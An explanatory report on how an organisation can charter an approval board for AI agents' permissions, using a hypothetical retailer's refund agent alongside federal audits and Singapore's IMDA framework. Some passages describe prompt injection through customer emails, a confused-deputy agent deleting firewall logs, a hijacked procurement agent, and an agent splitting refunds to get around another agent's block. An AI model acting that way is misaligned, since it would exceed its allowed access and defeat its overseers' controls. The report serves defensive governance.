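### Members, chair and quorum

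Without a membership clause, mostly people who want the agent deployed will attend. OMB requires members from IT, cybersecurity, data, budget, statistics, law, privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. Agencies must add others when relevant, such as procurement staff or the officials who run a programme, and may consult outside experts.

Even a list this long can leave out the people who would hear first about harm. At the VA, the teams that introduced the chat tools did not coordinate with the department's National Center for Patient Safety. In 2025 the center asked for an AI category in the system staff use to report errors and near misses, but nobody made a formal decision. The inspectors searched that system, which receives about 180,000 reports a year, and found no mention of AI. The tools may still have caused errors, because staff had no category for reporting them and no way to identify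 records that AI had helped to write. After the inspectors issued a warning in January 2026, VA leaders gave the center a seat on a subcommittee that assesses AI.

The retailer's fraud team is in a similar position. A board of seven could include it, along with information security, privacy, customer service, the digital team, delivery operations and a chair. Schuett and colleagues list company boards with 8 to 22 members, and suggest that larger boards can take more cases while smaller ones agree more easily. Seven is therefore reasonable for a company that mostly needs prompt answers. Martin Hale, the safety owner, would attend without a vote because he has his own power to refuse. An internal auditor could observe but should not vote, since internal audit must later inspect the board's work.

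OMB has an official at deputy secretary level chair the board, with the chief AI officer as vice-chair. A junior chair would struggle to get test results from a reluctant department or to refuse a director's request. The retailer's chief operating officer is senior enough, but customer service reports to her, so the general counsel would be a better choice.

The quorum is the smallest number of members who can take a valid decision. Its effect depends on how the board counts votes. In an example from Schuett and colleagues, a board of ten needs six votes to pass anything if a majority means a majority of all members. If seven attend and only those present count, as in Meta's bylaws, four votes are enough. Under that rule, a quorum of four on the retailer's board of seven would let three people approve refunds, possibly without anyone who knows about fraud. The charter should therefore name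 roles as well as a number, and require the fraud and security members to be present for any vote on money.

Schuett and colleagues warn that too high a quorum can instead bias a board towards inaction. That is safe when the board is considering a new permission, because the agent goes without it until the board meets. It is unsafe when an existing permission has turned out to be dangerous, because the agent keeps it, so two members should be enough to suspend a permission until the next full meeting. The charter also has to settle whether members may send deputies to vote. Meta's bylaws forbid voting by proxy, and the same rule at the retailer would stop the fraud team from sending whoever happened to be free.

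### Conflicts of interest

A conflicts clause sets out when members must stay out of a vote. The digital team's manager should explain how the refund agent works and then leave, because his team built it. The member from customer service should do the same. The remaining five members are still a quorum. The test should be whether a member's targets or budget depend on the agent under discussion, because a broader rule that excluded everyone with some interest in AI would leave an internal board with nobody to vote.

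The federal rules are weak on conflicts of interest. OMB expects an agency's chief AI officer both to promote AI and to oversee how the agency manages its risks, and lets the same person waive safeguards. An official fact sheet from April 2025 described these officers as "change agents and AI advocates", according to MeriTalk, a government technology news outlet. Boards can also acquire a conflict by running projects themselves, since a board that has spent months on a pilot may find it hard to recommend ending it. FedScoop reports that the Small Business Administration told GAO its AI governance council was engaged in pilot projects while officials were still updating the agency's AI policies.

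Members also need protection from people who dislike their decisions. Schuett and colleagues recommend that a company should be able to remove a member only for a special reason, such as a breach of the code of conduct, and by a special majority, never for the substance of a decision. Members of an internal board are also employees, so a manager who cannot remove them from the board may still withhold a promotion. Fixed terms help a little because they make an early departure noticeable.

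### Advise, decide or set the rules

The clause on decision rights determines what kind of board the retailer has. An advisory board gives an opinion, and a manager then decides. This is quick to set up and leaves the manager plainly responsible, but the manager can choose not to consult the board or to ignore its advice.

Schuett and colleagues describe external advisory boards at Google and Axon. In 2019 Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council with eight members, who were to meet four times a year and publish a summary of their discussions. Employees petitioned to remove two controversial members, and another member, Alessandro Acquisti, publicly resigned in protest at the council's setup. Google shut the council down a week after announcing it. The case shows how easily a company can dissolve a board that exists only at its discretion, and how much depends on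 the first appointments. We can learn almost nothing from it about whether Google would have listened to the council, which had so little time to give advice.

Axon, which makes Tasers and other police equipment, provides a better test of an advisory board. In 2022 it announced plans for Taser-carrying drones in schools without first consulting its AI and Policing Technologies Ethics Board, which had worked for three years. Nine of the board's eleven members resigned. The members could comment only on what the company brought to them, and their strongest sanction was to resign, which they could do only once. If the charter had barred Axon from announcing a product before the board gave its opinion, the announcement would have breached it, though the board still could not have refused the drones. The company later set up a new council that gives feedback on a limited number of products.

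A board with decision-making power can issue binding refusals. Meta's Oversight Board was the only ethics board with this power that Schuett and colleagues knew of in 2023. It works through a separate company funded by a trust, and Meta pays the trust several years in advance so that the company cannot use the next payment as leverage. Even binding decisions rest on a contract, so the worst legal consequence for a company that ignores one is liability for breach. An internal board has no contract with its own employer, so its refusals hold only while senior management backs them. The retailer can strengthen these refusals technically by having the payment system reject any new permission that lacks the board's approval reference.

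The board would take too long if it decided everything. If it meets every two weeks and handles six requests each time, it gets through 156 a year and would need almost two years to review each of the 300 agents once. Members would soon be approving requests they had not read.

A board that sets rules avoids this by leaving most decisions to owners. For example, it might allow any agent to read delivery records if the agent has its own identity and an owner who reviews it monthly. The board would then never see those requests. The federal system resembles this design. OMB sets minimum safeguards for high-impact AI and tells agencies to let trained officials "at the lowest appropriate level" accept the risks of each use. M-25-21 gives the boards only a general duty to coordinate and govern. Its clause on boards does not require a quorum, a voting rule or the power to refuse, so an agency could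 comply with a board that only holds discussions.

The more specific powers belong to the chief AI officer, who may overrule a finding that a use is not high-impact and may waive a safeguard for a particular system. A waiver requires a written risk assessment and is allowed only if following the rule would increase the overall risk to rights or safety or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer cannot delegate this decision, must confirm each waiver annually and must report it to OMB within 30 days. The agency must also publish a summary. These are good conditions, and the retailer could copy most of them. However, it should give the power to the whole board, because a federal chief AI officer acts with "other relevant officials" but does not need their consent.

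When owners make decisions within rules, someone has to check how they apply those rules. A VA leader told inspectors that the department's guidance was to push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level. The inspectors acknowledged that this matched OMB's wish to remove unnecessary bureaucracy, but thought it had left the chat tools with too few safeguards. Each quarter, the retailer's board could read ten randomly chosen approvals that owners gave on their own, and tighten a rule if the board would have refused several of them.

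### Whether committees dilute responsibility

One argument for having Joan Pryce decide alone is that an investigator would then know whom to ask. If seven people approve the refund agent and it then pays fraudsters, each can say that the other six agreed. Each may also have read the papers less carefully because six others were reading them. Schuett and colleagues raise a related concern that teams may assess risks less thoroughly if they expect an ethics board to do it for them.

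But she may lack the expertise to judge the payment software or spot a new kind of fraud, and she would be deciding on her own request. Naming her as the only decision-maker makes it easier to assign blame afterwards but doesn't improve the decision.

The two arguments concern different tasks, since a group is better placed to find objections and one person to answer for the outcome. OMB's procedure for high-impact AI divides the work in roughly this way. Someone in the agency who had no part in developing the system reviews its impact assessment, and the comments go to the official who must sign to accept the risk. At the retailer, the board could decide on the permission while one named person signs to accept the residual risk. The minutes should record each member's vote by name, since "the board was content" would again obscure who was responsible for the decision.

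The retailer's decision rights combine a board that decides with one that sets rules:

| Decision | Who decides | Who can refuse or challenge it |
|---|---|---|
| Let an agent read data or draft text for staff | Named owner, within the board's rules | Safety owner may refer it to the board |
| Let an agent send messages to customers | Named owner and safety owner together | Either may refer it to the board |
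| Let an agent pay money, delete records or change accounts | Board, by majority of those voting | Safety owner may refuse; either side may appeal to the directors' risk committee |
| Accept residual risk | Named owner up to £10,000 a weekend; finance director above that | Safety owner may refuse |
| Renew a permission without changes | Both owners | Board may call it in |
| Waive one of the board's rules | Board, for 90 days at most | Safety owner may refuse |
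| Narrow a permission or halt an agent | Either owner; the duty manager out of hours | Nobody's consent needed; the board reviews it afterwards |

Under these rules, Joan Pryce cannot sign for the £15,000 weekend risk in the register because it exceeds her limit. She can ask the finance director to sign, or pay for weekend checks to bring the figure within her limit. Martin Hale can be overruled only on appeal to the directors' risk committee, not by Pryce or the board.

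### Deadlines, appeals and emergencies

A board with no deadline can refuse an agent by never discussing it. The department may then bypass the board, for instance by running the agent under a clerk's login. The charter might give the board ten working days from receiving complete papers, but it also has to specify what happens if the board misses that deadline. Treating silence as approval lets the most agents through when the board is busiest, while treating it as refusal means the board never has to give reasons. For permissions that involve money, the safest arrangement is to withhold the permission until the board decides and require the chair to explain the delay to the directors.

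Without an appeals clause, Joan Pryce would probably take a refusal to the chief executive in private. A formal appeal to the directors' risk committee puts both sides' reasons on paper. A board member who lost a vote should also be able to appeal an approval. If anyone could appeal on any ground, the committee would rehear every difficult case, so the charter might require new evidence or a procedural error. Schuett and colleagues suggest that directors could overrule an ethics board only if they reach the same majority as the board did, which would make a 6–1 refusal much harder to reverse than a 4–3 one.

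The emergency clause covers urgent requests for more permission. It doesn't cover halting an agent, which should never depend on a meeting. Meta's bylaws require eight weeks' notice for meetings in person and two days for remote ones, with an exception for imminent emergencies. During a postal strike, the retailer's customer service department might want the refund agent's daily limit raised from £5,000 to £15,000 by the next morning. If it had to wait out the ordinary notice period, the department would be tempted to raise the limit before getting approval. Under the emergency clause, the chair and the safety owner could together approve the increase for seven days, after which the payment system would restore the old limit unless the board had extended the increase. Any two members should also be able to call a special meeting, so that the board can respond quickly to bad news without waiting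 for management to ask.

### Records, reporting line and review

The decision record should include the board's conditions and the reasons for any objection, because a list of approvals alone is of little use to an investigator. Meta's bylaws require minutes to reach members within a week, which is soon enough for a summary of the discussion. But the retailer needs the decision itself in writing before the agent gets its permission. Otherwise, people will write the record with the outcome in mind.

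The reporting line determines who hears the board's warnings. Schuett and colleagues recommend a direct channel to the company's directors, ideally to a risk committee. If the retailer's board reported to the head of digital instead, its warnings about the digital team's agents would go first to the person responsible for building them. Long reporting chains are also a problem, because a board member may have to persuade several groups before anyone acts. A patient safety specialist on the VA subcommittee that assesses AI could face this. The subcommittee and the workgroup on AI in healthcare have separate charters, and both sit under an IT committee that makes recommendations to three higher bodies.

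The board should also report when it can no longer do its job. The IRS introduced quality reviews of its AI inventory in 2024, then suspended them in early 2025 after cuts to the governance team's staff. Officials accepted incomplete entries, and GAO found that 62 entries in the June 2025 inventory had at least one quality problem. The retailer's charter could require the chair to tell the directors when the backlog passes a set limit, and could bar new high-risk agents until the board catches up.

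Charters go out of date. M-25-21 replaced a memorandum only about a year old, so any agency that had copied the earlier wording into its charter had to revise it. An annual review is a sensible minimum, with another after any serious incident. The directors should approve changes so that the review board cannot quietly extend its own powers or reduce its duties. An expiry date would force a review, but the charter must also specify who takes over if the review board lapses, to avoid repeating IP Australia's mistake with its interim committee.

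### What auditors found in federal agencies

Federal agencies had trouble with AI governance well before M-25-21. Stanford HAI's *Federal AI Leadership and Compliance* (2025) notes that assessments of earlier directives had found weak and inconsistent implementation. Nextgov's *DHS must do more to appropriately govern AI, watchdog finds* (2025) reports that an inspector general credited the Department of Homeland Security with having a chief AI officer and several working groups and task forces, but identified 20 areas for improvement. MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns* reports that GAO found the Small Business Administration had published none of the AI inventories required for 2021 to 2024.

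The most detailed findings since then are in the USDA Office of Inspector General's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* (2026), which covers the Department of Agriculture's compliance with seven of M-25-21's requirements. The department had appointed a chief AI officer, prepared a compliance plan, released a strategy and published an inventory, but it had not updated its IT policies, written a policy on generative AI or put the minimum safeguards for high-impact AI in place. The deadlines for the two policies had passed in December 2025, while the safeguards were not due until 3 April 2026, just after the inspectors finished their fieldwork.

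The inspectors also found that 73 of the department's 82 operational AI uses had no authorisation to operate, which is a senior official's formal decision that a system may run. A 2014 departmental regulation already required this approval for every IT system. The inspectors asked for the department's assessments of eight uses that looked high-impact from their descriptions, and found that the IT office had not performed or documented them. They attributed the failures to a process that put AI adoption ahead of controls.

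This is strong evidence that an organisation can appoint the right official and publish the right plan while most of its AI bypasses the approval step. It is weaker evidence about boards, because the seven requirements did not include the governance board, whose members may have objected to these systems or never heard of them. The department agreed to introduce a checklist for IT purchases and have the chief AI officer or a delegate approve or deny each submission. That would establish clear authority to decide, but the authority would rest with one official who also has to promote AI.

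At the IRS, business units approve their own AI uses for operation. In February 2026 the agency reintroduced a team review of high-impact uses. The team includes tax professionals, data scientists and lawyers, and it checks that the required safeguards are in place. This review is more like the retailer's board than anything at the Department of Agriculture is, but GAO had largely completed its audit by then and generally did not assess the new policy. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Audit of HHS Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), announced in July, will examine whether the Department of Health and Human Services has set up AI governance that meets federal requirements.

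## How a request for permissions is decided

The retailer now has a charter, so it can decide Joan Pryce's request to let the refund agent pay customers. Singapore's framework for AI agents offers a published method for deciding such requests. K&L Gates' *Singapore's New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI (2026)* (2026) dates the framework's launch to 22 January 2026 and describes it as non-binding. IMDA issued a revised edition in May, after comments from more than 60 companies, and added advice on managing changes to agents. CNA's *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly* (2026) reports that the government was reviewing its frameworks in October, so another revision may follow.

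IMDA's framework is specifically about AI agents. It lists risk factors but gives no scores or thresholds, so each organisation has to work out how to make a decision from them. The case studies are companies' own accounts of their systems, and none compares losses with and without the method.

### What the owner submits

Pryce first has to explain why the job needs an agent. If the retailer uses a fixed rule to refund parcels that the carrier reports as lost, the agent needs to handle only disputed cases, and she can ask for a lower daily limit.

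She then lists every permission the agent would hold after the change. Her request adds only one, but the reviewers need to see it alongside the agent's existing permissions to read order records and write to customers. The form also covers who can send text to the agent, which other agents it exchanges work with, how anyone would discover a wrongful refund, and how quickly someone could stop the payments. The digital team can copy much of this from the register.

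A map of the agent's work should accompany the form. IMDA recommends taint tracing, which means following untrusted data through a system to see what it can influence. At the retailer, the agent reads a customer's emailed complaint, decides that the parcel never came, and calls the refund tool. Only the agent's judgement prevents a refund on a false complaint. A reviewer who sees this on the map will probably ask for a software check against the carrier's records before the refund tool runs.

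### Setting the risk tier

IMDA treats risk as a combination of how bad the harm would be and how likely it is, and lists five factors for each. The retailer can compare the agent's present work with the work Pryce proposes:

| IMDA's factor | Replies only | Replies and refunds |
|---|---|---|
| **Impact** | | |
| Tolerance of error | A wrong message annoys a customer | A wrong refund costs money |
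| Sensitive data | Names, addresses and orders | The same, plus payment references |
| Access to external systems | Customers' email | Customers' email and the payment provider |
| Scope of actions | Reads records, sends messages | Also pays money |
| Reversibility | A second message can correct the first | A fraudster is unlikely to return the money |
| **Likelihood** | | |
| Autonomy | Chooses what to write | Also chooses whom to pay |
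| Task complexity | Looks up a parcel | Judges a disputed account of events |
| Exposure to external systems | Any customer can write to it | The same, but fraudsters now have a reason to |
| Outside provider | Outside company supplies the model | The same |
| System complexity | Works mostly alone | Affects finance's refund-blocking agent |

The table shows that an attack becomes more likely even though nobody has changed the model. When the agent could only send messages, a fraudster had little to gain by deceiving it.

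The retailer should set the tier by the most dangerous thing the agent can do. The decision rights in its charter already follow this rule, so they can serve as its tiers: reading data is low, messaging customers is middle, and paying money, deleting records or changing accounts is high. Adding up scores for the ten factors would be a poor method because it can rank a dangerous agent below a fairly harmless one. Suppose each factor scores from 1 to 5. An agent that scores 5 for scope because it can delete the customer database, and 1 for everything else, gets 14 points, while a fairly harmless agent that scores 2 throughout gets 20.

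IMDA includes the case of Dayos, an automation company that sorted its own IT support tickets by how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. About 60% of tickets fell into the lowest tier, where the agent acts without an engineer and a reviewer audits a selection every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the fault, but an engineer must approve the repair. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes and changes to permissions.

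Dayos's question about human review is a useful addition to IMDA's factors, because nobody can properly check 20 refunds a minute. Dayos's lowest tier is more debatable. It includes password resets and access requests because Dayos considers every action in the tier reversible. An engineer can reverse a password reset, but if the agent gave the new password to an intruder, reversing the reset won't recover the files the intruder copied. The tier should depend on whether both the action and its consequences are reversible.

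The pharmaceutical company MSD sorts agents into five levels based on factors such as their permissions, their data and how closely people oversee them. Lower levels get a light review, middle levels get an impact assessment, and higher levels get an architecture review and, where appropriate, testing. MSD is also building software that enforces its policies while agents run, and will not allow the highest levels of autonomy until that software is in place.

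Some official advice would rule out Pryce's request at this stage. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six cyber security agencies from five countries wrote together, recommends that organisations use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. IMDA instead lets an organisation decide whether it can tolerate the residual risk, and its cases include an agent that runs a payroll. The two positions are compatible if limits outside the agent can turn a risky task into a low-risk one. That is plausible for refunds, since a payment system can cap the amount. It is harder to do for customers' personal data, because one leaked address may put someone in danger.

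### When harmless permissions combine

An agent can leak customer records only if it can both read them and send information out. With both permissions, it can send one customer's address to someone else who writes a convincing message. The retailer's agent already holds both, so the review of its refund request should also consider the risk of a leak, even though that risk is unrelated to refunds.

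Permissions to spend money can also create risks in combination. If an agent can both change a customer's bank details and issue refunds, a fraudster who deceives it can have refunds sent to his own account. The board might approve the two permissions six months apart, each for good reasons, without anyone considering them together.

Checking every combination of permissions is impractical because ten permissions make 45 pairs and 120 groups of three. Reviewers can more easily look for a few abilities that are dangerous together, such as reading text from outsiders, accessing private data or money, and sending information out or changing records. A request that completes a dangerous combination should go to the board, even if the new permission would be low tier by itself.

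The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical procurement agent with access to finance systems, email and contracts. The organisation checks these permissions only when it deploys the agent, and other agents gradually come to rely on the procurement agent's output. An attacker then takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow and gains all of the agent's access, which lets them alter contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out the actions.

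Security specialists call this pattern a "confused deputy", meaning a program that someone tricks into using powers they don't have themselves. In another of the agencies' scenarios, an agent can write to any file so that it can install security updates. An insider without administrator rights asks it to install an update and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent deletes the logs. The organisation had approved the agent's access for updates without noticing that the same access could be used to destroy evidence.

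Dangerous combinations can also form across several agents. Suppose one agent summarises incoming complaints and passes the summaries to another that pays refunds. A stranger's text can then reach the payment tool, though neither agent's register entry shows this. Reviewers therefore have to trace what passes from agent to agent.

One remedy is to assign reading and acting to separate agents and restrict what passes between them. The agencies suggest defined roles such as "Reader" and "Actuator", and IMDA recommends that agents exchange structured data instead of free text. At the retailer, the reading agent could send only an order number, an amount and a reason chosen from a fixed list. A fraudster might still get it to choose the wrong reason, but could not make it pass on an instruction to pay a different account. The agencies also suggest requiring several agents to agree before an action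 with moderate stakes. This adds less protection if the agents share a model, because a message that fools one may fool them all.

### The largest loss before a halt

The board needs an estimate of how much the agent could lose before anyone stops it. A simple formula gives one:

**Largest loss before a halt = refunds per minute × refund cap × minutes to detection**

The team that runs the retailer's Irish website has drafted its own request for a refund agent. The team proposes up to 20 refunds a minute, capped at €200 each, and expects staff to notice a fault within 30 minutes. The most a fault could lose in that time is 20 × €200 × 30, or €120,000. With 5 refunds a minute, a €50 cap and detection within 10 minutes, the largest loss would be €2,500.

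The second figure is 48 times smaller because slowing the agent and lowering the cap each reduce the loss by a factor of four, and faster detection reduces it by a factor of three. A slower agent makes some honest customers wait a little longer, a lower cap sends more claims to staff, and faster detection requires reliable alarms or someone on duty. If the agent rarely needs to make more than five refunds a minute, limiting its speed has almost no downside.

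Pryce's request also has a daily limit of £5,000, which the formula leaves out. At five refunds a minute and £40 each, the agent would reach that limit in 25 minutes. If detection takes longer, the daily limit determines the loss, as in her weekend estimate of £15,000.

"Detection" has to mean the moment payments stop. If an alarm sounds after 10 minutes and the duty manager needs another 10 to switch off refunds, the Irish website's smaller figure doubles to €5,000.

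The formula is also less reliable for slow losses. A careful fraudster might make ten false claims a day for €50 each, which would not trigger an alarm for unusual volume. After 90 days, the fraudster would have taken €45,000, or 18 times the supposed maximum. The formula still works if the board enters the true detection time, but nobody knows it in advance. To find slow fraud, staff have to examine some ordinary-looking refunds at random.

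The formula overstates the danger in one respect, because it assumes that every refund is wrongful and that the retailer recovers none of the money. But it counts only money the retailer pays out, so it omits the cost of correcting mistakes and the harm to customers, such as one who can't pay rent because the agent refused a valid claim.

Leaked data needs a separate estimate. If the agent can look up 60 customer records a minute, a ten-minute leak could expose 600 people. Stopping the agent prevents further leaks but does not make those records private again. The board should consider the number of people rather than convert it into pounds, because nobody at the retailer can justify a price for each leaked address.

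### What the retailer tests

IMDA recommends testing whether an agent completes its task, follows policy, uses its tools correctly and handles errors. Testers should examine each step as well as the final answer. For example, an agent that read three unrelated customers' records before correctly refusing a refund would still have failed.

Google and three Singapore government agencies found a fault of this kind when they tested agents that operate a computer much as a person does. In a significant number of cases, an agent that helped people apply for social assistance included personal details that the application did not need. Its recorded reasoning sometimes treated the details as relevant, or treated everything it had received as required. In another test, text from a malicious chatbot sometimes led an agent to visit arbitrary web addresses.

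The consultancy Knovel tested whether users of a property company's internal agent could obtain information they had no right to see. Testers logged in to accounts with restricted access and asked indirect questions over several turns, for example about a hotel's revenue from a property employee's account. They compared the answers with those authorised users received. The retailer's fraud team could do the same by logging in as one customer and trying to learn another's address.

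One successful run proves little, because an agent can respond differently to the same message. Even a long series of successes leaves some doubt. An agent that wrongly pays 1% of claims has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 random test claims without a mistake. At 200 claims a day, it would issue about two wrongful refunds daily. Fraudsters make this worse because they don't choose their claims at random, but repeat any story that works.

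The reviewers should also test the agents together. The refund agent might pass every test when tested alone, then start splitting large refunds when finance's agent blocks them. A realistic copy of the payment system would let the digital team check for this without risking money.

### Review and conditions

The fraud team tries to trick the agent, the security team checks its identity and permissions, and the privacy officer examines the data it can reach. Martin Hale, the safety owner, reads their findings, and Pryce may change her proposal before the board votes. For instance, if the reviewers find that the agent treats any claim with a police report number as genuine, Pryce could exclude theft claims from her proposal until the digital team fixes the fault.

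IMDA recommends limits on an agent's tools, its autonomy and the area it can affect. The board might approve the refund agent on these conditions:

| Condition | Refund agent |
|---|---|
| Tools | Can refund only to the original payment method |
| Amounts | £40 per refund, £5,000 a day and five refunds a minute |
| Autonomy | Must follow the steps in the returns policy; no goodwill payments |
| Human approval | Refunds above £40, and second refunds to a customer within 30 days |
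| Rollout | One region and £500 a day for the first four weeks |
| Checks | Staff review payments every day, including weekends |
| Expiry | 90 days after full launch |

Refunding only to the original payment method blocks the bank-details fraud, even if someone later gives the agent permission to edit accounts. The weekend checks reduce the estimated loss to about £5,000, which Pryce has the authority to accept.

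IMDA advises organisations to require human approval for high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions, and gives payments as an example of irreversible ones. It also describes an arrangement in which a person approves only payments above a set amount. Without such a threshold, the advice taken literally would require a person to approve every refund, and the agent would save little time. The board has to choose the amount and decide how long each approval lasts. In Tencent's coding agent, for example, approval to edit files lasts for one session, while approval to run a particular command can be permanent, although the software can prompt for approval again if a later command looks suspicious.

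A gradual rollout limits the harm from faults that the tests missed. Singapore's Government Technology Agency gave coding agents to its own employees first, for use on low-risk systems and without connections to outside tools. It built central logging during this phase and then began to widen access. The retailer should decide before its pilot what result would justify the full daily limit. Otherwise, four weeks without a reported disaster will probably count as success, even if nobody has checked the refunds.

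### Turning the decision into software

The board's conditions protect the retailer only if its systems apply them. Goujon (2026), in *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems*, separates the parts of a system that propose, decide, issue and enforce an authorisation, so that an agent cannot act on its own proposal. The book is a conceptual preprint with no empirical results, but the same division is useful for granting permissions. Pryce proposes the permission, the board decides on it, the access team issues it, and the payment system enforces it. An engineer who could do all of this alone could raise the daily limit without anyone else knowing.

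*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, from Amazon's cloud computing business AWS, describes one way to enforce permissions, using a gateway between agents and their tools. The gateway checks every request that passes through it against written rules, whatever the agent has concluded from a customer's message. It offers no protection if the agent can bypass it with a password for the payment system, so the access team must make sure that the agent has no such password.

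AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives an example rule, written in the Cedar language, that lets only a user named John issue refunds, and only for less than $500. The gateway refuses any action that no rule permits, and a rule that forbids an action overrides any that allow it. Hale could therefore suspend refunds by adding one prohibition, without finding every rule that permits them.

The rule in the example also differs slightly from the stated requirement, which allows refunds of "$500 or less". The rule permits only amounts below $500, so the gateway would refuse a refund of exactly $500. This would only inconvenience a customer, but it shows that the rule in force can differ from the approved wording. AWS offers to translate plain English into rules and warns that the wording must be precise. A board might accept "small refunds for genuine customers", but software can't check a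 request against that phrase because it doesn't define "small" or "genuine".

The access team should test the finished rule as well as read it. AWS provides a sample test that attempts a $750 refund, which should be refused. The retailer should try refunds of £40 and £40.01, then a £40 refund after the daily total has reached £5,000.

The last of these tests matters because Cedar applies each rule to a single request, without counting earlier ones. Under a $500 limit, an agent could make 1,000 refunds of $499 and pay out $499,000 without breaking the rule. Another system has to keep a running total, which at the retailer would be the payment system. Terminal 3, a data privacy company, describes a ceiling of this kind in IMDA's framework. Before each monthly payroll, the human resources director issues a credential, valid only for that payroll cycle, that specifies which records the agent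 may read and the largest total it may transfer. Secure hardware blocks and logs anything outside those terms.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn about software that checks an agent's permissions only at start-up and then keeps relying on the result. If the board lowered the refund cap on Tuesday, an agent that started on Monday could continue to use the old one. The agencies also advise organisations to prohibit agents from changing their own permissions, since an agent that could do so could remove its other limits.

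Singapore's financial regulator has worked with banks and technology firms on similar controls. Xinhua's *Singapore unveils safeguards framework for AI agents in finance* (2026) describes checkpoints that verify and record an agent's proposed action before it happens, to keep the agent within a set mandate and risk limits. Firms have tested the checkpoints in areas including payments and compliance reviews, but Xinhua does not report the results.

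### What triggers a new review

The board's approval rests on the agent as the reviewers tested it. When something important changes, the retailer has to ask whether the approval still makes sense:

| Change | Why it matters | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| New tool, such as one that edits accounts | It may complete a dangerous combination | Board |
| New model | The agent may judge the same claim differently | Both owners after repeating the tests; board if results get worse |
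| New data source, such as carriers' emails | Outsiders gain another way to influence payments | Board |
| New user group, such as independent sellers | They may have different motives and ways to cheat | Board |
| New instructions | The agent may pay more people without any new permission | Both owners if the change affects who gets paid |

IMDA recommends sorting changes by risk. Minor ones, such as refining a prompt, can have a light review, while a new model or more autonomy may need a full one. Critical changes that affect high-stakes decisions may need a new risk assessment immediately. But refining a prompt is risky for the refund agent. The returns manager's instruction during the postal strike was only a sentence in a prompt, and it could have cost the retailer more than switching to a new model. The retailer should sort changes by their possible effect on payments and customers,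 not by the size of the edit.

A new user group can require a different design. Stability Solutions, a blockchain company, runs 26 internal agents with broad access to company information. When it built an agent to answer outsiders' questions, it gave the agent a separate, selected set of information and had employees check incoming messages. The company expects to drop the manual checks as the agent improves. Under the retailer's rules, dropping them would trigger a review because outsiders' messages would then reach the agent directly.

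Suppliers may make changes without a request. A contract can require a supplier to give notice before it replaces a model. By default, MSD restricts each agent built into purchased software to its supplier's own products, so a new feature that reaches into other systems stays blocked until someone at MSD approves it. The retailer could use the same default so that it doesn't have to spot every supplier announcement.

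### Why most requests never reach the board

If each of the retailer's 300 agents changes four times a year, they will generate 1,200 requests a year. A board that meets 24 times a year and considers ten requests each time can handle 240, or 20%. To decide them all, it would need to consider 50 per meeting. In a three-hour meeting, that leaves less than four minutes for each, which is not enough to read the test results for a refund agent.

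Of the other 960 requests, software can decide those in the low tier by applying the board's standing rules, such as the one on reading delivery records, as long as granting them doesn't create a dangerous combination of permissions. Requests in the middle tier go to the named owner and the safety owner.

Dayos's figures are for IT tickets, not permission requests, but they give a rough idea of the workload. If the retailer's requests split the same way, 720 would follow automatic rules, 360 would go to the two owners and 120 would go to the board. The board would have five new requests per meeting and time left for renewals and appeals. Hale would have about seven requests a week on top of his work for the board, so he might become the new bottleneck.

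The main risk in this system is that a dangerous request gets a low tier and never reaches the people who would have refused it. Suppose 5% of the 960 requests handled outside the board each year, or 48, should have gone to it. The board samples ten approvals a quarter, so it would see about two of the 48 over the year. It has roughly an 87% chance of finding at least one, so it would probably learn that some requests are being sorted wrongly. The other 46 permissions would stay in force unless the board found the cause and searched for similar cases.

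Owners have an incentive to choose a low tier because it brings a faster answer and fewer questions. They can also reach a high-risk result through small steps, such as raising a refund cap by £5 every month. After each change, software should therefore set a minimum tier based on the agent's full set of permissions. The owner could raise the tier but not lower it, and any tool the software doesn't recognise would go to the board. The sample should also favour requests just below a tier boundary, where mistakes are more likely to matter.

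Putting too many requests in the high tier wastes the board's time. If the software wrongly sent 96 of the 960 to the board, they would take up 40% of its capacity and leave members less time for the refund agent.

Automatic sorting can also repeat one mistake many times. Someone might put "adjust loyalty points" in the low tier because no money changes hands, although customers can spend the points in the retailer's shops. Every agent that asked for the tool would then get it without a proper review. The board should approve the list of tools and their tiers line by line, and recheck the list whenever a tool gains a new function.

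## Whether approval boards prevent failures

Joan Pryce may wait weeks for a decision on the refund agent, and seven people must read her papers. The wait is worthwhile if the retailer has fewer wrongful refunds, leaks and deleted records than it would have without a board. No published study appears to have tested this by comparing organisations that have an agent review board with similar ones that don't. The existing evidence comes from experiments in which individuals approve agents' actions, from boards that approve changes to ordinary software, and from surveys of executives.

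### Experiments on approving agents

*LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance* (2026) comes closest to a study of a board. The researchers used language models to simulate boards with different degrees of trust in AI. The boards voted on proposals to transfer executive decisions to AI agents and, for comparison, on ordinary business proposals. The simulation can't show whether human members would vote the same way, or whether the agents the boards approved would later cause harm.

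Experiments have tested individuals who approve single actions. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), participants who saw a conventional approval prompt approved 66 of 120 unsafe requests, or 55%. Those who saw the relevant facts in a chronological log approved 39 of 120. Those who saw the same facts organised around consequences approved 29, or 24%, but the difference between this display and the log could be due to chance. Approval of legitimate requests also fell, from 92% with the conventional prompt to 86% with the fullest display.

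Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. This suggests that the retailer's board may benefit more from the map of the refund agent's work, which traces the steps from a customer's email to a payment, than from an extra member. The payment system's own limits still seem necessary, since even the best-informed participants approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests.

The retailer's board leaves most requests to standing rules, which did worse than case-by-case approval in one experiment. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) randomly assigned some participants to write permission rules in advance and others to approve an agent's actions one at a time. Among the first 94 participants, the written rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than case-by-case approval did, with a margin of error of about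 15 points. Only 16 of the 94 wrote rules. A board with a security specialist and time to test its wording would probably write better rules, but it should still try each one on some real requests before relying on it.

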